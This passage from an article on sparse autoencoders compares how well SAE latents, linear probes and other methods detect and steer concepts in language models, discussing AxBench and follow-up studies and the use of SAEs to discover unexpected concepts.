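| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The two rows for SAEs show that much of the detection problem came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled training texts to find the best latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe has an even starker gap between detecting and controlling a concept, with nearly the best detection and nearly the worst steering, so the gap is not specific to SAEs.

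The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Easy tasks make it hard to tell methods apart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing, all nine scores listed for one dataset are at least 0.991, while those for another range from 0.551 to 0.856.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor scores for SAEs. But the published labels cannot explain why latents chosen using labelled texts also steered badly.

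### Whether readable latents steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs yield better latents for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how accurately written descriptions of its latents predicted when those latents were active, and scored steering as in *AxBench*.

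They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The association was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents and was absent for those with 520 or more.

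To find latents with a strong effect on the output, Wang and colleagues then amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. They grouped latents by the size of this change, steered with different groups and kept the best one for each SAE. An earlier method, the output score, instead measures how far amplifying a latent promotes the tokens associated with it.

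| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selection clearly matters, although choosing the best group by its steering score probably inflates the last column. The abstract also overstates the new method's advantage over the output score, giving it as 52.52%. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. In the table, the new method's scores are 13–41% higher.

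After selection, τ fell to 0.08 and was no longer significantly different from zero. The experiment doesn't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that interpretability may even be harmful among the best steering latents, because the interpretability score still described each SAE as a whole, while the steering score now came from a few selected latents. Testing the suggestion would require comparing individual latents within the selected group. The results do show that an SAE's average interpretability score poorly predicts how well its best latents will steer.

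### A partial reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because the labels were poor. They replaced the labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent became a candidate for a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

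Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA on several forums but remained below prompting, so the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" needs qualification. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score came from the original concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. But the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, which is the part of the score that depends most directly on whether the label is right.

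When both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected latents still steered better than random ones. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so latents that matched the tags well often had the expected effect without being selected for causal influence. These results are more favorable to readable latents than those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, since this one matched individual latents to tags, while Wang and colleagues compared average scores for whole SAEs.

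Another possible reason for the low scores in *AxBench*, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, is that it used the same steering strength for every latent. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Errors by the judge may matter more. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were about the intended topic, yet the judge scored them zero on whether they included it.

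They describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and do not recommend it for practical use when a prompt would work. They consider it useful for checking labels. If amplifying a supposed baseball latent makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an artifact of the dataset used to produce it.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs in March 2025. Later that year, Kenny Peng and colleagues responded to the growing criticism by arguing that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, not acting on known ones. The evidence on known concepts mostly supports them. Mueller and colleagues found that probes recovered the four concepts in their experiments much better than SAEs did, and advise using supervised methods whenever the concept is known in advance.

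Supervised methods cannot replace SAEs for discovery in the same way, because someone has to name a concept and supply examples before training. An SAE produces thousands of candidates without anyone specifying a concept first, a difference Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Even if steering with a candidate fails, the candidate is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means.

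In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, a latent with the misleading label "cryptographic keys" drew Moghadasi and Ghaderi's attention to the object in the sentence, which they had not expected to matter. They could then test this hypothesis without the SAE. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the model failed on 75–93% of the prompts that mentioned keys. This finding was more reliable than the original latent, which ranked first in only one of the five sets.

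A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 most relevant latents, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. But the SAE's latents came with labels and examples, which made the connection to keys easy to spot.

But the researchers could have found this connection without an SAE. They had written the prompts from a list of eight objects, so a table of failure rates by object would have shown it. A harder test would use ordinary text, where nobody knows which properties to tabulate. Researchers could give the same failed and successful examples to an SAE and to a language model that reads them, then count how many of each method's hypotheses hold up on new data.
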